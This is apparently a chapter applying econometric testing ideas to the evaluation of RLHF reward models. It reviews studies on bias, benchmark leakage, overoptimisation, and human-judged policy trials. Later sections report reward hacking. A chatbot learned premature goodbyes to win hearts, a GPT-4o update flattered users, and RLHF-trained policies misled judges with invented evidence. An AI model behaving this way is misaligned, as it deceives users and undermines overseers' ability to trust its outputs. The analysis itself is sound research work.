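The team tested the method on whether a film review begins with a vowel, an attribute that should make no difference to its score. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews, with errors in 30 per cent of its words, scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also fixed the errors and raised the score to −5.6, so an estimate from this single rewrite would wrongly conclude that the opening vowel lowered the score by 2 points. Rewriting it again to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an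 effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the estimates from double rewriting stayed near zero however many errors the team added, while the other estimates moved further from zero as errors increased.

The method assumes that the side effects are the same on average in both directions, and that they add the same amount to the reward whether or not the response has the attribute. The first assumption could fail for length. A language model might add new facts when lengthening a response and drop caveats when shortening it, so the two versions would differ in substance. Engineers should read a sample of the rewrites before paying annotators to judge them.

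When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than when they compared naturally long and short responses. Much of the apparent bias towards length may therefore reflect other qualities of longer responses. However, the method measures only the reward model's reaction, and the experiment also requires measuring people's.

### Comparing people with reward models

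In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to create 100 pairs of responses for each of five attributes, including padding, jargon and flattery. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The team then checked which version four reward models scored higher.

People preferred the padded version in 33.7 per cent of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1 per cent. For jargon, the figures were 20.9 and 47.5 per cent. The human figures have standard errors of four to five points because there were so few pairs, but the gaps of about 26 points are far too large to be due to chance.

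The jargon result shows why engineers need people's choices as well as the reward model's scores. At 47.5 per cent, the reward models seem almost neutral about jargon, which is a problem only because people dislike it. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one response had jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4 per cent of the time, probably because jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary responses. When the researchers varied jargon separately, people mostly preferred plain language.

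With flattery, by contrast, people and reward models favoured the flattering version about equally often overall but disagreed on about 40 per cent of individual pairs. These models would have passed a test of the average effect. Engineers should therefore also compare the forecast with people's choices within groups of prompts, such as requests for facts and requests for encouragement.

The experiment does not fully test the Bradley-Terry probabilities, because it counts only which version wins. It treats a two-to-one split among the judges the same as a unanimous vote, and a reward gap of 0.1 the same as a gap of 3. It also covers only English prompts and single-turn conversations.

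For some attributes, researchers can test a reward model against correct answers instead of human votes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) padded correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They compared how often five reward models scored the short and padded versions above the same wrong answer. An older model favoured the padded solutions. Several newer ones had the opposite fault, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one, apparently because their developers had tried to remove the bias towards length. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. Because the labels depend on correctness rather than annotators' choices, this tests agreement with what designers intend.

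Repairing one attribute can also create problems with others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be affected when developers correct for length. Engineers should therefore test several attributes after each repair. They could use written explanations of what a reward model favours to find attributes they had not thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) checks such explanations by giving a language model one explanation and two responses, and asking which response should score higher based on the explanation alone.

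### Who should see the held-out data?

Economists who ran tests based on randomised trials chose the holdout themselves and had access to it throughout, so readers have to trust that the economists did not adjust their models after seeing the held-out data. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* (Schorfheide and Wolpin, 2013) examines when it is worth hiding data from the people who build the models.

If the modellers are honest, it is better to use all the data than to hold some out. A Bayesian analyst gives each model a starting probability, updates it according to how well the model predicts all the data, and then combines the models' forecasts. Hiding half the data makes the result less precise.

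The argument for a holdout is that it guards against data mining, which here means revising a model until it fits and then reporting only the final version. Standard complexity penalties do not solve this problem because they count only the parameters in the final version, not the versions the modeller tried and discarded.

Schorfheide and Wolpin describe a government that has tested one level of school subsidy and wants to forecast the effect of another. It hires two modellers and rewards each for how well their model fits. In simplified form, each model says that

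attendance = β × family characteristic + θ × subsidy + noise, with θ = β

The restriction θ = β plays the same role as the assumption that families treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's wages. It lets the modeller learn about the subsidy's effect from differences between families. A modeller who has all the data can improve the fit by quietly dropping the restriction. But the estimated effect is then almost the same as the simple difference between subsidised and unsubsidised families, which the government could have calculated without a modeller.

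Under the alternative arrangement, the government gives the modellers only some of the results. Each modeller submits a probability distribution for the effect that the full experiment will show, and is paid according to the logarithm of the probability density they gave to the actual result. This rewards modellers for reporting what they believe. For a yes-or-no event, someone who believes the chance is 60 per cent expects a score of −0.67 from reporting 60 per cent and −0.98 from reporting 90 per cent. After scoring the forecasts, the government releases all the data so that the modellers can re-estimate their models, and the final estimates lose no precision.

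In the numerical example, 500 families received the subsidy and 500 did not. The government did best by giving the modellers the results for only one arm, either the subsidised or the unsubsidised families, and withholding the other half. With much less data, the modellers could not estimate their models well, but if the government released much more, it kept too little to tell a good model from a bad one. When the true effect was large, the government identified the better model almost every time by releasing one arm, compared with at most about 85 per cent of the time when it released a mixture of both.

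The 50 per cent figure is specific to this example, and Schorfheide and Wolpin say the size of the benefit depends on the numbers they chose. They also assume that neither modeller responds to what the other might do. The more general lesson for reward models is to withhold a whole condition instead of a random share of every condition. In the padding experiment, developers could see people's choices about the original answers while another team withheld the choices about the padded ones.

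### Leaks and repeated tuning

Public benchmarks give developers a similar incentive to improve a score, without the protection of a hidden holdout. Some test questions also enter the training data by accident. *RewardBench* (2024) warned of this, and *Skywork-Reward* (2024) later searched popular preference datasets for long word sequences from the benchmark's prompts. One dataset, Preference 700K, had 15,349 contaminated prompts. The first version of Skywork's own dataset, with about 80,000 pairs, had 5,402, and a cleaned version had 445.

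The reward models trained on the cleaned data scored higher, so a leak does not always inflate a score. A leak still makes the score hard to interpret, because no one can tell how much of it comes from the model having seen the questions. *BAITBENCH* points out that searching for matching words can also miss a paraphrased question.

The problem now extends to the language models from which engineers build reward models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public models that had received only their initial training, using examples from 20 benchmarks. Some wrote out other test questions in full, with answer options and answers that were not in the input. A team could therefore clean its preference data thoroughly and still start from a model that had memorised the test.

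Researchers can detect whether a model has memorised a benchmark by testing it on altered copies. Lambert describes researchers using slightly changed mathematics questions in this way when a developer has not disclosed its training data. The altered questions of Wu and colleagues can serve the same purpose, since a reward model that had memorised RewardBench could score 100 per cent on the original and fail on the copies.

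Repeated tuning can inflate a score even if no test question leaks into the training data. Suppose a team makes 20 versions of a reward model, all with a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and tests each on 1,000 pairs. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score 72.7 per cent on average, and the best of 100 would score 73.6. In practice, versions tested on the same pairs tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller, but a team that published only its best score would still tend to overstate the model's accuracy.

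A sealed test set reduces both risks. A separate team writes the prompts, collects people's choices and keeps both off the public web. Developers submit a frozen reward model. The team returns a rounded score and limits the number of attempts, because developers can learn something about the hidden data from each score. Companies with different policies would often need their own sealed sets. After enough attempts, the testing team should release the set for training and collect a new one.

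### Recording forecasts in advance

Even with a sealed test set, developers can interpret the results too generously. If padding reduced people's preference for a response by 4 points and the reward model had predicted no effect, its developers might call the prediction close. To prevent this, they can record a forecast and its uncertainty before annotators make any choices, much as Pathak and Shi did before Boston changed its school choice plan.

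Suppose three teams forecast the effect of padding with normal distributions, whose standard deviations include the experiment's sampling error. People's choices then show an effect of −4 points:

| Forecast | Standard deviation | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| +11 points | 3 | −14.5 |
| −2 points | 4 | −2.4 |
| 0 points | 20 | −3.9 |

The first team scores worst because it was confident and wrong. The third team's forecast was vague enough to cover almost any result, so it scores better than the first but worse than the second, whose forecast was fairly precise and nearly right. If the second and third forecasts had seemed equally credible beforehand, this result would make the second 4.5 times as credible as the third.

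A reward model gives only the centre of such a distribution. Engineers could estimate the spread by training several copies on resampled data, measuring how much their forecasts differ, and adding the sampling error of the experiment. They should not adjust the centre, even if they suspect that the model overrates padding. An adjusted forecast might be more accurate, but it would test the engineers' knowledge of people, and the policy would still train on the unadjusted scores.

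## What happens when a policy is trained on the reward model and people judge the result?

In the padding experiment, the engineers chose how the responses would change. Training a policy on the reward model changes its responses in whatever way raises the score, including ways no engineer has thought of. The closest counterpart of a programme experiment is therefore to train a policy this way, then have people choose between its responses and the starting policy's without knowing which is which.

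This is a harsher test than economists usually face. Training a policy on a reward model works almost as if it were designed to expose the model's errors, whereas the Mexican government did not design its school subsidy to expose the errors in Todd and Wolpin's model. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a policy trained on the score learns to write both kinds. Suppose the reward model badly overrates one in every 1,000 responses that the starting policy writes. These responses would hardly affect accuracy on a random test set. But in best-of-1,000 sampling, at least one would appear on 63 per cent of prompts, and it would tend to get the highest score and be selected.

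### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on each of nine reward models and had people judge the results. They wanted to know which offline measures of a reward model predict how much people like the resulting policy, and they published the best candidates as a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

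The researchers assembled 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare responses from two anonymous AI systems and vote. The rest came from tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each of nine reward models scored them all. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top-scoring response to each prompt with a random lower-ranked one, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a copy of the base model on those pairs. All nine policies had the same prompts, pool of responses and training settings, and only the reward model used to choose the pairs differed.

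The team put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with the base model and two others that the team had not trained. About 6,100 people cast 12,190 votes without seeing the models' names. A Bradley-Terry model converted the votes into Arena scores, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score | 95% interval | Implied win rate against the base |
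|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 55% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 54% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 54% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 53% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 52% |
| None (the untrained base) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 49% |
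| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 49% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 49% |

The best policy gained 38 points. The 70-billion-parameter version of the base model scored 1228 without further training, so choosing the right reward model closed about three quarters of the gap to a model nearly nine times as large.

Four of the nine policies scored below the base, but only by 2 to 6 points, and their intervals overlap the base's almost completely. The votes do not show that training on those reward models did harm, but it brought no gain comparable to that from the best reward models. Larger reward models did not consistently do better. The one with 340 billion parameters came last, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 beat the 20-billion-parameter version by 31 points.

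Voters on such sites tend to like long, heavily formatted responses, so the team adjusted the scores for length and formatting. The best policy's lead over the base shrank from 38 points to 32, and the same four policies scored below the base. Style therefore explains only a small part of the gains.

The intervals account for noise in the votes but not for variation between training runs. Each reward model was used to train only one policy, and a second run with a different random seed might have scored a few points higher or lower. A difference of that size would have little effect on the 44-point gap between first and last place, but it could easily change the order of reward models ranked next to each other.

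### Which measures predicted the votes?

Frick and colleagues picked nine popular, recent reward models that did well on RewardBench. Among these, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores of the trained policies. Because all nine had done well on RewardBench, this result does not show that low scores are a good sign in general. As with RewardBench 2, a benchmark that can identify poor reward models may fail to rank good ones.

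The best predictor of the policies' later scores was plain accuracy on 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes between 20 other AI systems, with a reported correlation of 0.77. Judging each reward model mainly by the kinds of prompt on which it did worst raised the correlation to 0.80, which fits the idea that training exploits a reward model's weaknesses. Measures of whether a reward model ranked the 20 systems in the right order had almost no predictive value. A reward model can score whole systems correctly on average while misjudging many individual responses, and training uses the individual scores.

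A correlation of 0.77 from nine reward models has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. It is also the highest of 49, since the team tried seven measures on each of seven categories of prompt. If 49 independent measures had no connection with the outcome, the highest of their correlations would typically reach about 0.72. The real measures overlap heavily, so chance would produce less than that, but the 0.77 still needs to be confirmed on reward models that were not used to choose the measure. The votes used to test the reward models and the votes used to judge the policies also both came from Chatbot Arena, so part of the correlation may reflect what that site's visitors like and might disappear with other judges.

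Later studies, including those of Malik and colleagues, Ma and colleagues and Lai and colleagues, have repeated the training, but mostly without having people vote on the results. Malik and colleagues added a comparison that PPE lacked, a policy trained by DPO directly on the preference data with no reward model. It averaged 60.3 on their tests, only 0.4 points below the best policy trained with a reward model. Most of the gain over the starting policy was therefore available without a reward model.

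PPE was also a mild test of how far training can exploit a reward model's errors. With DPO, the reward models scored only responses that the base model had already written, so training could not find new responses that they would score too highly.

### How far can training go?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised harder against a reward model. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They fitted smaller reward models, the proxies, to most of those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

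They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses that the trained policy writes, of

log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy)

If training had doubled the probability of every response the policy now writes, the divergence would be log 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n sampling it follows from n alone and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Let d be the square root of the divergence. The gain in gold reward then followed these curves:

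best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back. Both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, best-of-n sampling would give:

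| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Sixteen samples give most of the available gain, and somewhere past 1,000, extra samples make the result worse. The proxy's score would keep rising with every row of the table, so an engineer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop adding samples.

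Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula held. In econometric terms, this is a forecast for a nonrandom holdout, and it is better evidence for the formula than its fit to the results up to n = 1,000.

Larger proxy reward models and more data reduced overoptimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak true reward at nearly the same divergence from the starting policy. The usual penalty for this divergence worked only like stopping early, since the true reward at any given divergence was no higher with the penalty than without it. The team warns that this last result may depend on their settings.

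The formula also gives a reason to collect fresh comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did with their robots. Suppose engineers divide the distance d into k equal stages and fit a new reward model before each. If α and β stay the same, and the distances add up, the total gain is k times the gain over a distance of d/k:

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of refitting. It grows with the distance travelled, but only with the logarithm of the number of stages, so the first few refits help most.

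Independent normal errors in the score cannot make the true reward fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as far longer answers.

### What newer work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO also suffers from overoptimization, even though it trains no separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward, the reinforcement learning formula fitted DPO and similar methods well. A quadratic curve in d, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so those data don't show which formula is right.

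Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple selection problem. If responses have normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, the best of n is on average about σ√(2 log n) better than a typical one. Since the divergence K of best-of-n sampling is roughly log n, the gain from a perfect reward model grows with √K. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nobody can pick out a good response about which the data contain no information. In their model, the achievable gain is therefore roughly proportional to

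√(min(log M, K))

Training the policy past the limit set by log M, where M is the number of comparisons, brings no more true reward and risks overoptimisation. More data extends this limit very slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent.

They tested how peak gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line in M. A curve in log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, so the square root is unproven for that proxy, though the evidence from the larger proxies favoured it. The steeply diminishing returns to data are well established.

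All this work uses a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. This leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. It may also make the proxy reward models look better than they are, because two reward models can make the same mistakes. If the proxy and gold models both overrated confident errors, the experiment would record a policy's growing confidence as a real improvement.

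### Hearts from a million prompts

Meta ran this experiment on users of its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a response with a heart, which happens about once in 1,000 responses.

They first checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to attract hearts. For each version, they compared the average reward score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts Meta had seen in live trials. The correlation was 0.95, so the reward model did extremely well by the standards of the holdout tests in the previous section.

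The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, but the weight on the heart model was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on the heart model | Change in hearts | 95% interval | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.7% |
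| 0.1 | +9.7% | +0.7% to +18.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | +19% to +37% | 2.8% |

Users gave the heart-trained policies more hearts, as the reward model had predicted, but partly because of how users say goodbye. They often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so responses containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The policy with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye to people who had not finished, sometimes turn after turn. Both heart-trained policies asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their scores from the helpfulness model fell by 4 and 16 per cent.

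The correlation of 0.95 gave no sign of this because nothing had encouraged the ten earlier versions to say goodbye too often. Across those versions, friendlier responses and more hearts probably went together for ordinary reasons. Training on the heart model broke the connection between hearts and good conversations, much as a reform can break a pattern that held under the old rules.

The intervals are somewhat too narrow because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, even though they randomised by user and one user's prompts have a lot in common. With corrected intervals, the 28 per cent gain would still be distinguishable from zero, but the 9.7 per cent gain might not be, since its interval already nearly reaches zero.

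### A release that passed its trials

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. The company tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use in such trials. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their concerns against the positive results and released the update.

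The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. If so, the user trial could not have caught the problem, because it measured nearly the same approval that the model had just been trained to win. None of the company's pre-release evaluations measured flattery itself. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A trial lasting a few days can't show how months of agreement affect someone who relies on the model for advice.

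OpenAI had also tested each component separately, and each had looked beneficial. Economists face the same problem with government programmes. A tax credit and a training scheme may each work alone but interfere with each other when a government introduces both.

The case is limited evidence about reward models because OpenAI published no figures, called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new reward to see whether the flattery went away. It does show that a policy can please users in a randomised trial and still be withdrawn by its developers within days.

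### When approval rises and correctness does not

Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether people approve of a policy because it has improved. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used questions about a long passage that the model and the judge could both read, and programming problems whose solutions had to pass a set of tests. They trained policies with PPO and had 45 people judge whether answers were right, with three minutes for each question about a passage and ten for each program. Judges earned more for correct verdicts.

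Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions when the reward model came from Chatbot Arena votes, by 6.0 points when it came from judgements of similar answers, and by 14.3 points on the programs. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The judges also got worse at spotting errors. On questions that the policy answered wrongly both before and after training with the second reward model, they accepted 41 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 65 per cent after. The trained policies quoted evidence selectively or made it up, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple checks people tended to run.

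These results, which became a standard example of the dangers of RLHF, may not be sound. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they no longer found support for the original claim. The programming experiment is also limited as evidence here because it rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests instead of using a reward model fitted to people's choices.

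Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that this has happened in practice. But the figures above are weak evidence of how large the effect is under ordinary training. The experimental design is still worth keeping because it includes an independent check on correctness, without which a policy that learned to persuade would look the same as one that learned to answer correctly.

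### What a result can be blamed on

If people like the trained policy no better than the base model, the reward model may be poor, but there are other possible explanations. The optimiser may have failed to raise the score, or raised it too far. The base model may have had little room to improve, or may have been a bad match for the reward model, as in the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found. The judges may have missed a real improvement. Hausman and McFadden had the same problem interpreting their clothes-dryer test.

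PPE held the optimiser, the base model and the judges constant, so it supports comparisons between reward models, but it can't show that the same reward models would perform best under other conditions. The order might well change with PPO in place of DPO. In PPE, InternLM2-7B, which comes from a different family than the Llama base, produced the third-best policy, while the Llama-based Skywork model produced no improvement.

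Some extra measurements can narrow down the cause:

| Result | Likeliest place to look |
|---|---|
| The score itself did not rise | The optimiser or its settings |
| The score rose, but people did not choose the new responses more often | The reward model's scores for those responses |
| People chose them more often, but checked correctness did not rise | The judges, or the choices the reward model learned from |
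| One base improved and another did not | The match between base and reward model |

Engineers can also vary one part at a time. Malik and colleagues retrained their mismatched policies with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The poor results persisted, so the original penalty setting probably didn't cause them. A full design would train a policy for every combination of reward model, base model and optimiser, but three of each would already require 27 policies.

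Few teams could afford to train a policy on every reward model and have people judge the results. Frick and colleagues stopped at nine reward models because of the expense. Meta's team needed 256 high-end processors for one to two days per round of training, or between 6,000 and 12,000 processor-hours. The study of misleading answers took 150 hours of people's time for a few hundred questions. Small differences between policies also take many votes to detect. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true lead of 38 Arena points requires about 660 direct votes between two policies. Confirming that the last-placed PPE policy was really 6 points worse than the base would take about 26,000 votes, more than twice as many as the whole experiment collected.

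### Forecasting the votes first

Because these experiments are expensive, engineers should learn as much as possible from each one, and the easiest way is to write down a forecast before anyone votes. After training, the frozen reward model can score the trained policy's responses and the base model's responses to the same new prompts. As in the padding experiment, the average win probability forecasts how often people will choose the trained policy.

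Suppose the reward model forecasts that people will choose the trained policy 80 per cent of the time, and they choose it in 55 per cent of 1,000 votes. The outcome alone looks like a success, because 55 per cent is about three standard errors above an even split. But the forecast was wrong by 25 points, or 16 standard errors. If all the pairs were alike, the forecast would imply a reward gap of 1.39 and the votes a gap of 0.20, so only about a seventh of the predicted gain was real. A second reward model might forecast 53 per cent for its own policy and get 52. Its policy is slightly worse, but its scores still roughly match people's votes on the responses the policy now writes. An engineer who looked only at the outcome would pick the first reward model and might train on it for longer, where its errors would do the most damage.

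Ineffective training would not explain a large forecast error, because the new responses would score hardly better than the old ones and the forecast would be close to 50 per cent. A large error therefore points to the reward model or the judges. A correct forecast can't establish whether designers should want the judges' approval.

None of the experiments described here fully met this standard. Frick and colleagues already had the votes when they looked for measures that matched them. Meta's correlation of 0.95 came from trials that had already ended. For the trained policies, Han and colleagues claim only that the scores were correct in direction. Only Gao and colleagues made a forecast in advance, and it was of a model's verdicts rather than people's.

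The gain that people judge should fall somewhat short of the reward model's prediction, because training selects responses that the reward model overrates. Engineers could try to predict the shortfall from the overoptimisation curves by having people judge two lightly optimised policies, estimating α and β from the results, and forecasting the gain at a greater distance. This assumes that the curves hold for people's choices, which Gao and colleagues did not test. With the invented values used earlier, the best-of-n gains would be 0.80 at d = 1 and 1.05 at d = 1.5, and the forecast for d = 3 would be 1.2.

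Such a forecast magnifies small errors. If each of the two gains were measured with a standard error of 0.05, which would take about 2,000 votes apiece, the forecast would have a standard error of 0.60, too large to distinguish a substantial gain from almost none. Placing the two measurements at d = 0.5 and d = 2 would cut the forecast's standard error to 0.24 at the same precision, so engineers should test policies at widely spaced values of d before paying for more votes.

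## What does a rejection mean when every model is only approximate?

More votes make a forecast more precise, but they also make it easier to reject the model behind the forecast. No reward model describes people exactly, so with enough votes a powerful test will reject every model. Engineers therefore also need to know how wrong a model is and whether the error matters for how they plan to use it.

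### From thousands of comparisons to millions

A test's size is the probability that it rejects a correct model, which analysts usually set at 5 per cent. Its power is the probability that it rejects a model that is wrong by a stated amount. Suppose a reward model predicts that people will choose one kind of reply over another 73.0 per cent of the time, and the true figure is 73.2 per cent. With n independent choices, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.73 × 0.27/n).

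| Choices | Standard error (points) | Error ÷ standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.40 | 0.14 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 7% |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 4.5 | 99% |

The two shares imply reward gaps of 0.995 and 1.005, a difference too small to matter for training. A test with a thousand choices would rarely detect this difference, but a test with a million would almost always detect it and reject the model.

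Small samples have the opposite problem. If the true share were 65 per cent and the engineers had only 50 choices, the test would miss an 8-point error about three times in four.

A confidence interval is more useful here than a pass or fail. Suppose the engineers decide in advance that errors below 2 points don't matter. If people choose the first kind of reply in 73.2 per cent of a million choices, the 95 per cent interval runs from 73.1 to 73.3 per cent, so the model's error is real but too small to matter. If 33 of 50 people choose it, the interval runs from 53 to 79 per cent, so the model passes the test but could still be wrong by 20 points.

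### Errors that change a decision

How large an error engineers can tolerate depends on the decision they face. If a reward model forecasts that people will prefer a new policy 80 per cent of the time and the true figure is 60, the forecast is off by 20 points, but releasing the policy is still the right choice. A forecast of 51 per cent when the true figure is 45 is off by only 6 points, but it would lead engineers to release a worse policy.

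Gechter and colleagues use this idea to compare forecasts of government programmes. They score each forecasting method by the welfare that would result from following its recommendations, minus the cost of treating each person. In a hypothetical version for reward models, engineers decide whether to use a new policy for each of three equally common kinds of prompt. The new policy's extra running cost is equivalent to 1 point of win rate.

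| Kind of prompt | True gain from new policy | Forecast by model 1 | Forecast by model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | +6 | +12 | +6 |
| Encouragement | −3 | −8 | +2 |
| Code | +2 | +9 | +0.5 |
| Average error | | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Average net gain from following the forecasts | | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Model 2 has much smaller errors than Model 1, but engineers relying on it would adopt the new policy for encouragement, where people like it less, and reject it for code, where it is worth the cost. Model 1's predictions are all exaggerated, but they lead to the right decision in all three cases. If the engineers had to use one policy for every prompt, both models would lead them to choose the new one. Gechter and colleagues make the same point about subsidies. Methods that agree on whether to treat everyone or no one can disagree about whom to treat, so finer decisions are a stricter test.

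Lazzati and Metelli apply the same principle to learned rewards. They measure a reward's error by the loss in its intended use. When the reward is used to train a policy, the loss is the true reward that the policy misses. When it is used to compare two policies, the loss is the error in the estimated difference between them. The same reward can therefore be good enough for one use and not for another.

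### Which assumptions drive the answer?

An analyst needs to know how much the answer depends on a false assumption to judge whether the assumption matters. *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments* (Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) proposes a measure of how far an estimate moves when one of the data averages used to compute it changes slightly. The measure takes almost no computation, even for a complicated model.

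If a share p of annotators choose the first of two responses, the reward gap between them is log(p/(1 − p)), and the gap's sensitivity to the share is 1/(p(1 − p)). At 73 per cent the sensitivity is about 5.1, so if careless clicking had inflated the share by 2 points, the gap would be too large by about 0.10. At 95 per cent the sensitivity is 21, and the same 2 points would inflate the gap by about 0.42. The exact figure is 0.36; the estimate is higher because it assumes small changes. Near-unanimous votes therefore need much more careful checking than close ones.

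When an estimate combines several sources, the sensitivities show how much each one contributes. In the earlier example with shares of 70, 70 and 75 per cent, the efficient estimate of the gap between A and C gives the direct votes a weight of 0.64 and the indirect evidence through B a weight of 0.36. A reader who thinks the indirect evidence is too high by 0.2 can subtract 0.07 from the estimate without refitting anything. The same three economists formally define this kind of openness in *Transparency in Structural Research*, and favour ways of achieving it that need little extra computing.

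A neural network has no such simple formula, but *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) describes an early version of the method that would suit one. The analyst works out how the estimates and some easily understood statistics vary together across samples, then calculates how the expected estimate changes with each statistic. Engineers could refit a reward model on many resampled datasets, each time recording its forecast of the effect of padding and how often annotators in that sample chose the longer response. If the two rose and fell together, the forecast would depend heavily on the annotators' habit of choosing longer responses, which may have little to do with padding.

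Assumptions about the noise need a different check because no average in the data corresponds to them. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2023) lets the distribution of the unobserved shocks vary within a chosen distance of the assumed one and computes the highest and lowest resulting forecasts. Comparing just two distributions shows why this can matter. Suppose annotators prefer each response in a series to the next one 70 per cent of the time. For responses two steps apart, the better one is predicted to win 84.5 per cent of the time with extreme-value shocks and 85.3 per cent with normal shocks. For responses four steps apart, the worse one is predicted to win 3.3 per cent of the time with extreme-value shocks and 1.8 per cent with normal shocks. Switching to normal shocks hardly changes the first forecast but nearly halves the second, and training tends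 to push policies towards large gaps.

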